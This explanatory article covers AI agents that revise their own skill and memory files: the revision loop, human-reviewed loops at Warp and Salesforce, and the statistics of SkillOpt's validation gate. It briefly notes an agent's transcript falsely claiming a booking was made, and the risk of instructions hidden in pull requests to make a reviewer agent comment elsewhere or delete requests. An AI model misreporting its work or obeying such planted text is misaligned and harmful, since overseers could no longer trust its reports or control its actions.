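# Agents that revise their own skills from past use, and the debate over "dreaming"

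## Skills, memory and the ways an agent can revise them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads a request, picks an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and picks again until it finishes the task. Many agents now also keep files from one task to the next: written procedures, called skills, and shorter notes about users, projects and past mistakes. Some systems let a model revise these files using records of its own earlier work. It can do this during a task, right after one, or in a separate offline pass that developers including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, call dreaming. Developers hope the agent will keep getting better at its job without anyone retraining the model. The worry is that the files will slowly get worse instead and nobody will notice.

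### Why an agent forgets

A session is one run of an agent. Its context, the text the model can take into account at a given moment, starts empty except for any files the software loads. As the agent works, the context fills with requests, actions and results, and the full record of these is the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things after the agent stops. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked the flight even if no reservation exists, so a model that learns only from transcripts can learn from its own false reports.

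An agent loses its context when a session ends. A user might tell a coding agent to install packages with pnpm, not npm, and the agent complies for the rest of the session. In the next session it uses npm again, because the correction exists only in the old transcript, which the new session doesn't load. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists having to repeat a correction from the last session as one sign that something belongs in a permanent file. Saving the transcripts isn't enough by itself, because they are long and mostly irrelevant to the next task, and Claude Code deletes old ones after a set period but keeps the memory files.

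### What counts as revising an agent's files

It is easy to confuse file revision with two other things that also make an agent seem to learn.

One is training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds. A change to the weights affects the model's behavior wherever people run it, and a person can't read through the change and correct it line by line. The other is compaction. When a long session nearly fills the context, the software can have the model replace the older turns with a summary. This helps the agent finish the present task, but the summary disappears with the rest of the context afterwards. According to the Claude Code documentation, an instruction given only in conversation may also be lost in compaction, but the software rereads the project's main instruction file from disk.

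Revising files means changing text that later sessions will load. The agent's weights stay the same, but it behaves differently because its context has changed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, draws the same boundary by splitting an agent into a model and a harness, its term for the workflows, memory, skills and tools around the model. Anthropic similarly excludes changed weights, learning within a single conversation and compaction from what it calls agent memory, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account of Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

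Text in a model's context influences its behavior but doesn't guarantee it. According to the Claude Code documentation, the model reads the instruction files and tries to follow them, but a user who wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides needs a hook, a script that the software runs at a fixed point. A better file therefore makes good behavior more likely, but only if the agent opens the file and acts on it.

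### Skills and memory notes

The Agent Skills website describes an open format in which a skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md. The file holds a name, a description and a set of instructions, and the folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent loads these in stages. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. At startup the agent sees only the skill's name and description. If a request involves a PDF, it reads SKILL.md, and if the PDF is a form to fill in, it also reads a second file on forms. It can then run a script that extracts the form's fields, without loading the script or the PDF into its context. Staged loading lets an agent keep many skills available while using little of its context.

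*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more abstractly as three parts: a root document of instructions, supporting resources, and the conditions under which the skill applies. A revision can change any of them. Editing a one-line description of the conditions can matter more than rewriting the instructions, because an agent that never loads a skill gets nothing from it.

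A memory note is text an agent writes in one session for use in later ones, and a memory store is the set of files that holds these notes. Claude Code saves notes about the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work, and places to look things up. It skips whatever it can work out from the code. An index file lists the notes, but only its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes enter the context at the start of a session, so if the agent writes too much, part of the index isn't loaded. For agents that run on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. The owner can make the folder read-only. The service saves a version at every change and keeps it for at least 30 days, and rolling back means copying an old version's text back into place.

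People usually distinguish skills, which hold procedures that somebody changes on purpose, from notes, which hold facts and preferences that the agent records as it works. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* mentions product managers and analysts who write skills, and teams can track every change with Git, the version-control system programmers use for code. The agent chooses what to keep in its notes by guessing what a future session will need.

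In practice, the line between skills and memory blurs. In its introduction to skills, Anthropic advises people to ask Claude, during a task, to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, which is a form of note-taking. Anthropic also hopes that agents will one day "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". Similarly, a memory note that begins as a fact about a server can grow through corrections into a six-step procedure for deploying to it. Whether a file is called a skill or a memory probably matters less than what checks an edit must pass before it takes effect. A team that keeps its skills in Git can require a colleague to read each change first, whereas a memory note normally takes effect as soon as the agent writes it.

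### History

The main ideas date from 2023. In *Generative Agents*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each of which kept a running list of its experiences. The model scored each experience for importance. When the total of recent scores passed a threshold, it generated questions about what had happened, wrote broader conclusions and added them to the list, a step the researchers called reflection. *Reflexion*, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, applied a similar idea to failed attempts. The model wrote a short diagnosis of each failure and read it before trying the task again. *Voyager*, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, set an agent to explore the video game Minecraft and build a library of programs that worked. After a second call to the model confirmed that a program had achieved its goal, the program was stored under a plain-language description so that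 the agent could find it later and build on it. None of these systems changed the model's weights.

The Voyager library was code that belonged to one research agent. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced skills as plain folders that anyone could write, and on December 18 it published the format as an open standard. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, noted that the standard's homepage already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code as adopters, and that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of its Codex agent by December 20. Public collections grew quickly, and the survey by Zhou and colleagues lists one platform with more than 700,000 skills and another with more than 300,000. Once many products could read the same files, maintaining them became a practical problem for people who had never built an agent.

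### The revision loop

Zhou and colleagues separate acquiring a skill from evolving it, which means changing a skill that already exists and checking whether the change should survive. Liu and colleagues put the process into a formula. In slightly simplified notation,

Xₖ₊₁ = I(Xₖ, Φₖ)

where Xₖ is the current version of whatever is under revision, Φₖ is the feedback available at that point, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The improver can be a model, a person, a test suite or some mixture. Unpacked into steps, with an agent that fills in customs forms as an invented example, the loop runs like this:

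1. **Collect traces.** The system saves transcripts, together with any test results, outcomes and comments. Eleven forms this month came back from the customs office.
2. **Diagnose.** A model or a person works out what went wrong and whether a stored file had anything to do with it. All eleven forms had the day and the month the wrong way round.
3. **Propose an edit.** The model adds, rewrites, merges or deletes text. In this case it adds a line about date order to the skill for forms.
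4. **Pass a gate.** A test or a person accepts or rejects the edit. The system might rerun the eleven forms, along with some others that had gone through without trouble.
5. **Deploy.** Later sessions load the new version, and their transcripts become the material for the next round.

It can be hard to diagnose why an agent failed. The skill may have given the wrong date order, or it may have been right and the agent never opened it or ignored it. In the second case, adding a line about dates fixes nothing and makes the file longer. To handle this, Memento-Skills, one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues review, has the agent work under a particular skill and identify the cause of any failure before rewriting that skill. It then runs unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) and rolls back the new version if it fails. EvoSkill, another system in the survey, keeps a candidate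 edit only if it raises performance on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in prompting the edit.

Many real systems skip steps. An agent that writes a note mid-task diagnoses and proposes at once, and no gate follows. A gate can also be weak. SkillWeaver, which builds skills for using websites, tests them with checks it generates itself. Zhou and colleagues caution that a pass may show only that the code doesn't crash immediately.

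### What an edit can rest on

An edit is only as good as the evidence behind it, and that varies a lot.

The firmest evidence is an automatic check of the task, such as whether the tests pass or the reservation is in the database. These checks take few resources and are repeatable, so a system can run them on every proposed edit. But they cover only what somebody thought to check. Anthropic's guide to testing agents describes a benchmark task in which one of the company's models was asked to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the benchmark marked it as a failure. A system that used that score to decide which edits to keep would reject any edit that taught an agent to use the loophole.

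Human comments can supply information that both the test and the model lack, such as why a team avoids a certain library. But they are slow and expensive to gather, and a single comment may reflect one reviewer's taste or one unusual case, so a person or a model has to decide how far it generalizes.

Usage counts show how often an agent loaded a skill and when it last did so. They require no extra work to collect and help with tidying up, but they don't show whether a skill is useful. A procedure for the annual audit will look abandoned for eleven months of the year, and an agent may often load a bad skill because its description sounds relevant.

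An agent often has only its model's own judgment of how a session went. This works for open-ended tasks that have no test, such as writing a report. But a model's judgments vary from run to run, and Anthropic's guide recommends calibrating them against human experts. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models asked to correct themselves without outside information can fail to improve their answers or make them worse. The risk is greater when the same model diagnoses the problem, writes the edit and approves it, because it is likely to miss its own misdiagnosis when it reviews the edit.

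Finally, a model can edit a file without any evidence, just because someone asked it to improve it. Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, studied this case by having models repeatedly rewrite experts' skills "without any task, run or judgment". The model then has little to draw on except its prior, which is what it would have written about the subject on its own.

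### Measuring improvement and drift

An evaluator can measure whether revision helps by testing the agent on the same held-out tasks with different versions of its files, while keeping the model and its tools fixed. If s(v) is the share of those tasks that the agent completes with version v, and version 0 is the original, then the gain at version v is s(v) − s(0).

An improvement is durable if that gain stays above zero, by more than chance would explain, as later revisions accumulate, and if it also survives a change of conditions, such as a newer model or a different mix of tasks. Establishing this takes a series of measurements, say at versions 1, 10 and 30, rather than a single before-and-after comparison. Gains may not survive a change of conditions. *Beneath the Surface* (Xiaobo Wang, Zimu Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that gains from revising an agent's harness were unreliable and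 carried over inconsistently.

Drift is a gradual change in the stored content that nobody chose and that lowers performance or safety, or departs from what the owners of the files intended. Falling performance appears as a decline in s(v) across versions, even though each edit may have looked harmless. Falling safety appears as an increase in how often the agent does something it shouldn't in a fixed set of risky situations. Departure from intent takes more reading to measure, but one can count how many of the rules the owners wrote into version 0 remain in version 30. An owner's deliberate deletion of a rule is not drift, even if it was a bad decision that lowered the score.

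Anthropic's guide recommends two kinds of test that fit this purpose. Capability tests use tasks the agent still mostly fails, so there is room to see improvement. Regression tests use tasks it should pass nearly every time, so any drop is a warning. An edit that helps with new tasks can break old ones, and a single average over both may hide the failures.

Chance makes it hard to tell whether a revision has improved an agent. An agent with an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks will average 50, with a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a gain of 3 points on one run is almost no evidence of improvement. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, compared seven methods of revising agents' prompts, skills and memories, and found that the typical margin between methods was smaller than the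 gap between two runs of the same method. Repeated trials reduce the noise but cost money, and a system that revises itself every night has to pay for them each time.

Held-out scores can mislead when they are also used to choose edits. *self harness harnesses that improve themselves*, a blog post on an experiment called Self-Harness, points out that the model proposing the edits was never shown the held-out transcripts, but the gate used the held-out scores to decide which edits to keep. After enough rounds, the surviving edits are partly the ones that happened to suit those tasks. A clean measurement needs a further set of tasks that neither the proposer nor the gate uses. It also helps to keep running version 0 alongside the latest one. If a website changes its layout and both versions get worse together, the website is the cause, and rolling back the skill won't fix it.

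## How Warp turns reviewers' comments into skill edits that a person merges

Warp makes a terminal, the program in which developers type commands, and sells tools for running coding agents. In its revision loop, edits to a skill are based on people's comments on an agent's work, and a person has to approve each edit before it takes effect. Segner (2026) gives a written account of the loop in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*. Zach Lloyd, Warp's founder, demonstrated it in May 2026 in an Anthropic webinar, *How Warp builds self improving agents on Claude*.

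### The noisy reviewer

Warp wrote a prompt that told an agent to check each new pull request for bugs and poor style and to leave comments. A pull request shows a programmer's proposed change to the code line by line, so that colleagues can comment before anyone merges it into the product. Lloyd reckons that a first prompt like this might be 80% right. The remaining faults were enough to irritate engineers, who complained on the company's Slack that the agent made a lot of noise and left "stupid comments" on their work.

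Warp first tried fixing the prompt by hand. Someone looked up the pull requests where the agent had done badly, tried to work out what had gone wrong, and rewrote the instructions. Lloyd doesn't think this is a bad way to start, but a person had to find the failures before each fix, and people start to ignore an agent that improves too slowly. Adding guidance to a general instruction file for coding agents also helped, though not enough. The engineers were already explaining what was wrong with the reviews, but the agent lost those explanations when each session ended.

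Revision by hand can go further than Warp's experience suggests. In *Building an internal agent*, the engineering executive Will Larson describes a company that mostly revises by hand. His team skims the agents' workflows every day to see how well they are working for people, and he considers this the most valuable source of improvements. Most of the prompts are in shared documents that anyone at the company can edit, and the messages an agent posts link to the prompt behind them, so a colleague who dislikes a message can fix the prompt. Larson meant the owners of the workflows to do most of this refining, but they do less than that, and the skills have ended up with a central AI team, which uses Claude to pull in logs of past runs and revise the files. Somebody still has to read the workflows every day, which is the work Warp wanted an agent to do.

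### One skill to do the work, another to revise it

Warp moved the reviewer's instructions out of the prompt and into a skill, which Segner calls the inner or base skill. A second, outer skill holds instructions for improving the inner one.

Lloyd's *How to build a cloud software factory* describes a day of this process. When someone opens a pull request, an agent loads the inner skill, reads the description, the changed lines and any specification, and writes its review to a file. Separate software posts the review as comments. The agent can't post them itself, because someone could hide instructions in a pull request that trick it into commenting elsewhere or deleting the request. People reply to the comments much as they would to a colleague's. Once a day, another agent loads the outer skill and compares what the reviewer suggested with how people responded. If it finds something that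 future reviews should take into account, it edits the inner skill and opens a pull request with the change. A person merges or closes that request, and the next review uses the latest merged version.

To test this, Lloyd left two pieces of feedback on a sample pull request. He told the reviewer to favor restructuring code over adding explanatory comments, and he praised its suggestion to add a timeout to web requests. The outer agent proposed an edit that incorporated both.

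Preferences like these don't apply everywhere, so Warp stores them apart from the general instructions. Warp's *Build a self-improving agent*, a guide to building the loop for issue triage, lets the outer agent edit only a companion file for the team's own repository, not the shared skill. Warp's *review-pr-local*, the companion file for reviews of its main product, instructs the agent not to ask for new tests that only vary the inputs to behavior an existing test covers. It also says that when a change is a first version, the agent should usually present timeouts as optional future work, so a reviewer that had turned Lloyd's praise for the timeout into a universal rule would break that instruction.

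The improver tends to turn comments into rules that are too narrow. Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts* describes Buzz, an agent that drafts replies to people who mention the company on social media. When a colleague objected that a draft sounded like marketing, Buzz gave itself a rule never to mention pricing in the first sentence. The colleague's point was closer to "lead with empathy, not a pitch" when someone is venting. Warp then wrote a separate skill for learning from feedback. With it, the agent asks why a failure happened and whether the cause would turn up in other cases, and checks its existing instructions before adding to them. Warp now advises its customers to prefer principles to rules.

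However, the improver has to guess more to infer a principle from a comment than to write a rule, and a wrong principle does more damage than a clumsy rule. The rule about pricing affects one sentence in a few replies, whereas a principle about empathy affects many replies that nobody has commented on.

### A missing label, from comment to edit

In the webinar, Lloyd demonstrated the loop on an agent that triages issues, the bug reports and feature requests that people file on GitHub. Ben, a Warp employee, had filed an issue in a demonstration repository reporting that an app showed users a raw HTTP response, the technical text a server sends back, instead of a friendly error message.

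Filing the issue triggered an agent that loaded the triage skill. The agent analyzed the likely cause, listed the related files and suggested a direction for the fix. Lloyd thought it did all of this well, but it didn't apply the "ready to spec" label, which tells contributors that they can start writing product and technical specifications. A missing label can hold up work at Warp. Osmani reports in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software* that Warp's triage labels every new issue as ready to build, ready for a specification, short of information or best left for later, and that the label starts the next agent.

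Ben wrote in a comment on the issue that he'd have expected the label "since the design requirements are clearly defined". Carly Ryan of Anthropic, who hosted the webinar, pointed out that he had given his reason as well as his expectation, which makes the comment easier for an agent to use later.

The improver normally runs on a schedule in Oz, Warp's system for running agents in the cloud, but Lloyd started it by hand. It logged in to GitHub and ran a Python script that fetched the recent issues, then saved a summary of them to a file and read it into its context. Because the script comes with the outer skill, the improver doesn't write new collection code on every run, which would use more tokens and might work differently each time. Warp's guide recommends gathering three signals for a triage agent: labels that a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) changed, issues that a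 maintainer reopened after the triage agent closed them, and comments that explain why the triage agent was wrong.

The agent found three comments from Ben about what it should have done differently. The outer skill told it to propose the smallest edit that would account for them. The agent added guidance that any issue reporting a genuine problem should get the "ready to spec" label, whether or not anyone has settled what the interface should look like. It then opened a pull request that listed the comments behind the change. Lloyd said he would approve and merge it, and the next triage run would then have the new guidance. The demonstration ended without a second run on the same issue to check whether the agent would now apply the label.

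The edit doesn't quite match Ben's comment. He wanted the label because the design requirements were clear, but the new guidance applies it to issues whose design is still partly undecided. Both descriptions can fit one issue if people know what the app should do but not how it should look. The other two comments may also have influenced the wording. Still, the new text covers many issues that Ben never looked at. Lloyd said the edit made the agent apply labels more aggressively, and that he had told the improver to generalize from a small sample for the demonstration.

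Other corrections push in the opposite direction. In *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills*, Lloyd describes an issue that the agent marked as ready to implement. He changed the label to "needs info" and explained that it was unclear whether the new feature should come with a setting. To fit both kinds of correction, a triage skill needs a rule for which open questions can wait for the specification and which should go back to the person who filed the issue. An improver that makes the smallest edit to fit each week's comments may never add that rule, and the skill could alternate between marking such issues ready and asking for more information.

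### When the comments are wrong

Segner advises teams to assume that some feedback will be wrong. The improver should have enough context to check a comment before acting on it, the team should decide whose comments count, and a person should either filter the feedback or review the final edit. In the webinar, Lloyd suggested giving senior engineers' comments more weight than junior engineers'. He also prefers a few detailed comments to many thumbs-down ratings, because you can't tell from a rating what was wrong. Neither he nor Ryan had a full answer for how to handle contradictory comments.

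Restricting the comments to senior staff probably removes some errors, but then the skill reflects the taste of fewer people. It also makes the final review more important. Warp's guide suggests that the final reviewer ask whether the proposed principle generalizes or is "another specific rule in disguise", whether it stays within the companion file, and whether it improves the agent's reasoning or just fixes one case. Warp warns customers not to skip this step, since merging a bad edit creates more work than it saves. But a reviewer can answer all of these questions by reading the text, without running the agent, and an edit that reads well can still make the agent worse.

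### Salesforce's limits on each round

Salesforce, the business software company, runs a similar loop in which an automatic test checks the agent's edit before a person approves it. Sechdeva reports in *Closing the Loop* that reviewers there kept making the same comments on colleagues' skills. The first submission took three days to merge and drew eighteen comments on structure and conventions, and the next contributor got the same ones. So the team built a skill that writes other skills and put the reviewers' usual demands into it, after which merging took two days.

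The loop revises this generator. It runs weekly, but only if people have merged at least 15 pull requests for new skills and no earlier improvement is still waiting for review. The software collects the reviewers' comments and discards replies from authors and bots. A model groups duplicate comments and ranks the patterns by frequency times severity. An editing agent then makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines.

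The edited generator next has to pass three sets of tests. In one, agents with more than 80 other skills installed receive 20 requests, only half of which should cause a generated skill to load. A script then checks 21 formatting rules, and a model grades the quality of the instructions. If any result gets worse, the loop abandons the edit. Otherwise it sends a draft pull request to a person.

The cap keeps each proposal short enough to read properly and limits the damage from one bad round, but it doesn't limit the total change over many rounds. At 100 lines a round, the loop could replace every line of a 500-line skill in five rounds, with each reviewer seeing only a modest edit.

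Sechdeva measures success by how often the same comment recurs. If reviewers made a point on five pull requests in one period and on none in the next, he concludes that the generator now accounts for it. As the generator improves, its skills need fewer comments, so fewer patterns recur often enough to prompt an edit, and the edits get smaller or stop. The loop made changes in only two of six cycles. The first cycle fixed gaps in the main instructions, such as repository names that the generator had hard-coded, and the sixth changed only reference files.

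Then Salesforce changed its conventions for the header of a skill file, and the generator kept using the old ones. Reviewers flagged the stale guidance on five pull requests. The seventh cycle scanned 34 pull requests, found ten patterns and applied five changes, the most the cap allows. The loop could respond only because those reviewers had noticed the problem and written it down, though Sechdeva writes that only the system noticed the drift.

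### Better agents or tired reviewers

A fall in repeated comments is weak evidence that the generator has improved. Three of Salesforce's six cycles stopped before making any edit because there wasn't enough new signal. Sechdeva takes this as a sign that the system was running out of things to fix, but the threshold he describes counts merged pull requests, not comments, so the cycles could also have stopped because few new skills were merged in those weeks.

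Reviewers also get tired. Sechdeva acknowledges that the method breaks down where people approve pull requests without reading them, because such reviews leave nothing to learn from. In FOSS Force's interview *CEO Zach Lloyd on the benefits of open sourcing Warp* (2026), Lloyd says maintainers burn out during review, when they have to work out what an agent's code was supposed to do. Warp built its loop partly because people ignore an agent that annoys them. People who ignore an agent don't comment on its work, so a useless agent can receive as few comments as an excellent one.

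A team could plant known faults in pull requests to check whether reviewers are leaving fewer comments because the work has improved or because they are missing more. Suppose the team plants ten faults in each of two batches of the same size. Reviewers catch eight of them in the first batch and three in the second, and leave 60 other comments on the first and 20 on the second. If each of those other comments marks one real fault, and real faults are about as easy to spot as planted ones, the first batch contained about 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 real faults and the second about 20 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 67. Comments fell by two thirds, but the estimated number of real faults fell by only about a tenth.

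Salesforce eventually wants to make the human reviewer optional. It has applied the same loop to the bot that reviews skills, using as feedback the suggestions authors quietly adopted, the ones they disputed, and the problems people caught that the bot had missed. Once the bot is reliable enough, Sechdeva expects it to give final approval. Pull requests for some less risky files already merge without a person. But human comments restarted the loop after the conventions changed. If people stopped reviewing, the loop would lose its record of what the bot misses, and the team would need another way to notice that its standards had changed.

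### Warp's evidence that the loop works

Segner's article appears on the website of Anthropic, which supplies models to Warp, and Warp sells the platform that runs the loop. The article includes no measurements of the code reviewer before and after the loop. When a webinar viewer asked how to measure progress, Lloyd said that "if I'm being totally honest" people were looking at figures such as time to merge and judging for themselves. He hoped to eventually feed those figures back to the improver, a step Segner recommends in the article.

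Warp itself argues in *What Metrics Actually Prove AI Coding Agents Are Working?* that a count of the pull requests agents shipped means nothing unless the team knows its figures from before it used agents. Yet Kodithala, in *The missing feedback loop for software factories*, reports that Warp's agents helped ship over 300 pull requests in a week and that the company merged more than ten improvements to its agents in a few days. These figures are evidence that people use the loop and accept its proposals, but not that the agents got better.

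Kodithala's post describes a change in where the evidence comes from. Warp used to have a Slack channel where staff posted complaints about agents. Now a model grades a sample of completed runs, a quarter of them by default, against written criteria, and an improver looks for the causes of the failures. In one run, an agent took 275 actions, repeatedly capturing and zooming in on the screen, to check a one-line change to a page's styling. The resulting edit added an instruction to read the page's structure and computed styles when framing a screenshot. The model keeps grading even when reviewers leave no comments, but the loop now also depends on its judgment of what counts as a failure. A person still decides on each edit; Warp states in its current documentation that "nothing is adopted on its own".

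Warp concedes in *Closing the loop with self-improving cloud software factories* that these loops "don't provide true A/B testing", meaning a direct comparison of two versions. For such comparisons it offers benchmarks, which run different configurations on the same fixed tasks. One benchmark of three model settings on interface work took 21 hours of agent time and cost about $330, so a team is unlikely to run one for every small skill edit. Testing how a skill sorts issues should be much cheaper. Warp could run the triage skill with and without the "ready to spec" edit on a hundred old issues and compare the results with its maintainers' final labels.

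## How SkillOpt keeps only the skill edits that pass a test

SkillOpt, a method from Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities, runs the agent with the edited skill on a set of tasks and keeps the edit only if the score goes up. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats the skill file as something to train, much as engineers train a neural network, but does not change the weights of the model that uses the file. At Warp, by contrast, a reviewer can approve a skill edit after reading it, without running the agent.

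### One round of training

SkillOpt needs a collection of tasks and an automatic way to score each attempt. By default, it uses 20% of the tasks for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing. Training tasks supply the transcripts that prompt edits, scores on the validation tasks determine which edits are kept, and test tasks measure the finished skill. One model, called the target, does the tasks, and a separate model, called the optimizer, edits the skill.

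1. **Run.** The target attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill in its context, and the software saves the transcripts and scores.
2. **Read.** The optimizer reads the transcripts in groups of eight, with failures and successes in separate groups. It looks for patterns that recur within a group and proposes passages to add, replace or delete.
3. **Merge and trim.** The optimizer merges duplicate proposals, ranks the rest and keeps at most four. This limit falls to two as training goes on. Yang and colleagues call it a textual learning rate, after the setting that controls how far a network's weights move in one step.
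4. **Test.** The software applies the edits to make a candidate skill, and the target attempts the validation tasks with it.
5. **Keep or reject.** If the candidate scores higher than the current skill, it takes its place. If not, the software records the failed edits and the drop in score, and shows them to the optimizer for the rest of the epoch (one pass through the training tasks) so that it doesn't propose them again.

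After four epochs, the software exports the version with the best validation score as best_skill.md and runs it on the test tasks.

SkillOpt also has a slower kind of revision. From the second epoch on, the target repeats 20 training tasks with the previous epoch's skill and with the current one. The optimizer compares the results and writes guidance into a section of the file that ordinary edits can't change. In the paper, this guidance must also pass the validation test. But according to Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide*, the released software by default inserts it into both the current and the best skill regardless of the score. The guide also says that users can't switch off the validation test, but under the default settings the exported file will include some text that never had to pass it.

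### The acceptance rule

Let J(s) be the average score of skill s on the validation tasks, sₖ the current skill and c the candidate. Then

sₖ₊₁ = c if J(c) > J(sₖ), and sₖ₊₁ = sₖ otherwise.

A candidate skill replaces the current one only if it scores strictly higher on the validation tasks. If the current skill passed 12 of 20, the candidate must pass at least 13. The recorded score therefore never falls, but the skill's true performance still can, because the score is only an estimate from a small number of tasks.

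The rule also judges all the edits in a candidate together, so a bad edit can cause a good one to be rejected. *EVISKILL* (2026) examined this in Trace2Skill, another system that writes skills from transcripts. A model chose up to three promising edits from revisions that had failed validation, and applying only those edits could improve the skill. The improvement appeared on the training tasks, which had prompted the edits, so it may not carry over fully to new tasks.

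### Results in 52 comparisons

Yang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, 5.4, 5.4-mini, 5.4-nano and 5.2) and two open Qwen models on six benchmarks, for 42 combinations of model and benchmark. They also ran GPT-5.5 on five of the benchmarks inside two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, adding ten more combinations. They compared SkillOpt with using no skill, a skill written by an expert, a skill that a model wrote in one attempt, and four automatic methods (Trace2Skill, TextGrad, GEPA and EvoSkill). Not every method was run in every combination.

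SkillOpt had the best score, or tied for it, in all 52. With GPT-5.5 it raised the average over no skill by 23.5 points in direct use, 24.8 in Codex and 19.1 in Claude Code. These are GPT-5.5's test scores in direct use, in percent:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | No skill | Expert's skill | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Questions about supplied text | 77.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Editing spreadsheets with code | 41.8 | 72.9 | 80.7 |
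| OfficeQA | Questions about office documents | 33.1 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA | Questions about images of documents | 78.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Multiple-choice mathematics | 37.6 | 38.4 | 66.9 |
| ALFWorld | Chores in a simulated house | 83.6 | 91.8 | 95.5 |

The expert's skill already achieves nearly two thirds of SkillOpt's average gain. SkillOpt's lead over it averages about 9 points, and more than half of that lead comes from the mathematics benchmark.

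The main results may also be slightly too high. Yang and colleagues tried various settings on SearchQA, SpreadsheetBench and the mathematics benchmark, and for each benchmark the score in the main results equals the highest test score that any setting reached with the standard split of tasks. If the researchers chose the settings after seeing test scores, the main results are biased upward. The default settings scored 87.1, 77.5 and 61.3, respectively. Those scores still beat using no skill by about 24 points in mathematics and 36 on spreadsheets, so the choice of settings can't explain most of the gain.

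Skills also transferred between models, though unevenly. A spreadsheet skill trained with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 9.4 points, compared with 11.4 from a skill trained for that model. The same skill raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by only 3.0 points, compared with 19.0 from its own. The mathematics skill raised the two smaller models' scores by 4.5 and 5.6 points. All of these gains are relative to using no skill, which is a weak baseline. GPT-5.4-nano scored 26.5 on spreadsheets with the transferred skill and 41.8 with the expert's, so replacing the expert's skill with the transferred one would have lowered its score.

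Skills sometimes transferred much better between coding agents. A spreadsheet skill trained in Codex raised GPT-5.5's score in Claude Code from 22.1 to 81.8, slightly above the 80.4 it reached with a skill trained in Claude Code itself. In mathematics, the same transfer added only 1.6 points.

### How much the gate contributes

Yang and colleagues tested the method with different parts removed, using GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks. Removing the record of rejected edits lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points, and removing the limit on edits per step lowered them by 1.8 to 4.0. The largest drop, from 77.5 to 55.0 on the spreadsheet benchmark, came from removing both the slow revision and the notes the optimizer keeps between epochs.

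Most of the smaller differences could be noise. With the default limit of four edits, the mathematics score was 61.3 in one of the paper's comparisons and 56.5 in another. That 4.8-point gap is larger than any drop in the mathematics score from removing a component.

None of these experiments tests SkillOpt without the gate. Yang and colleagues credit the gate with keeping harmful edits out, and point out that it accepted only one to four revisions to each of the six skills they examined. But a gate that rejected edits at random would also let few through.

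In *SkillOpt-Lite*, Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) come closer to a direct test. They gave a coding agent one batch of transcripts and let it edit the skill with no validation. On mathematics and DocVQA, the edited skill beat the one SkillOpt produced after four full epochs. On spreadsheets, it did worse than the skill they started from. They also built a simpler version of SkillOpt that drops the slow revision and the record of rejected edits but keeps the gate. Averaged over five models, this version scored 69.7 on spreadsheets, against 57.1 for the original. The slow revision, which looked essential in the original ablation, therefore seems replaceable.

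There is little other evidence on the gate. *Agentic Skill Optimization over Lie Algebroids* (2026) ran SkillOpt with a very small model and eight validation tasks, once with the gate and once accepting every edit. The gate rejected one of two candidate edits, but both runs reached the same best score, one task above the baseline. In *MultiEvoSkill* (2026), which uses five separate checks on each edit, removing any one of them lowered scores by 1.5 to 14.7 points. That supports gates in general, but those checks include a vote by a jury of models and tests of the skill's structure, neither of which SkillOpt has.

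### Luck with 20 validation tasks

Suppose that with its current skill an agent passes 60% of all tasks of a certain kind, and the validation set has 20 of them. The standard error of the measured pass rate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points. One task is worth 5 points, so a gain of one task is less than half a standard error and proves very little.

Suppose the current skill has a true pass rate of 60% and scored 12 out of 20, and the optimizer proposes an edit that doesn't change the true rate. The edited skill still has about a 42% chance of passing 13 or more tasks, which is enough for the gate to accept it. If the optimizer proposes ten such edits, the chance that the gate accepts at least one is over 99%. The highest-scoring of the ten will show a pass rate of about 76% on average, although its true rate is still 60%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, or the optimizer's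 curse.

A lucky score can also make SkillOpt reject good edits later, because it stores the score of an accepted skill and compares later candidates with it. If SkillOpt accepts a worthless edit that happened to score 15 passes, the next candidate needs 16. An edit that really raises the pass rate to 70% then has a 24% chance of acceptance, compared with 77% against the original score of 12.

This example somewhat exaggerates the noise because it gives every task the same 60% chance of passing. In a real set, the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, and the results of those tasks vary less from run to run. Zhou, Peng and colleagues accounted for this in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) by estimating each task's difficulty from repeated runs. They then simulated a gate that compares a skill with an identical copy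 of itself. When the gate accepted any higher score, it accepted the copy 24 to 41% of the time on validation sets of at most 30 tasks.

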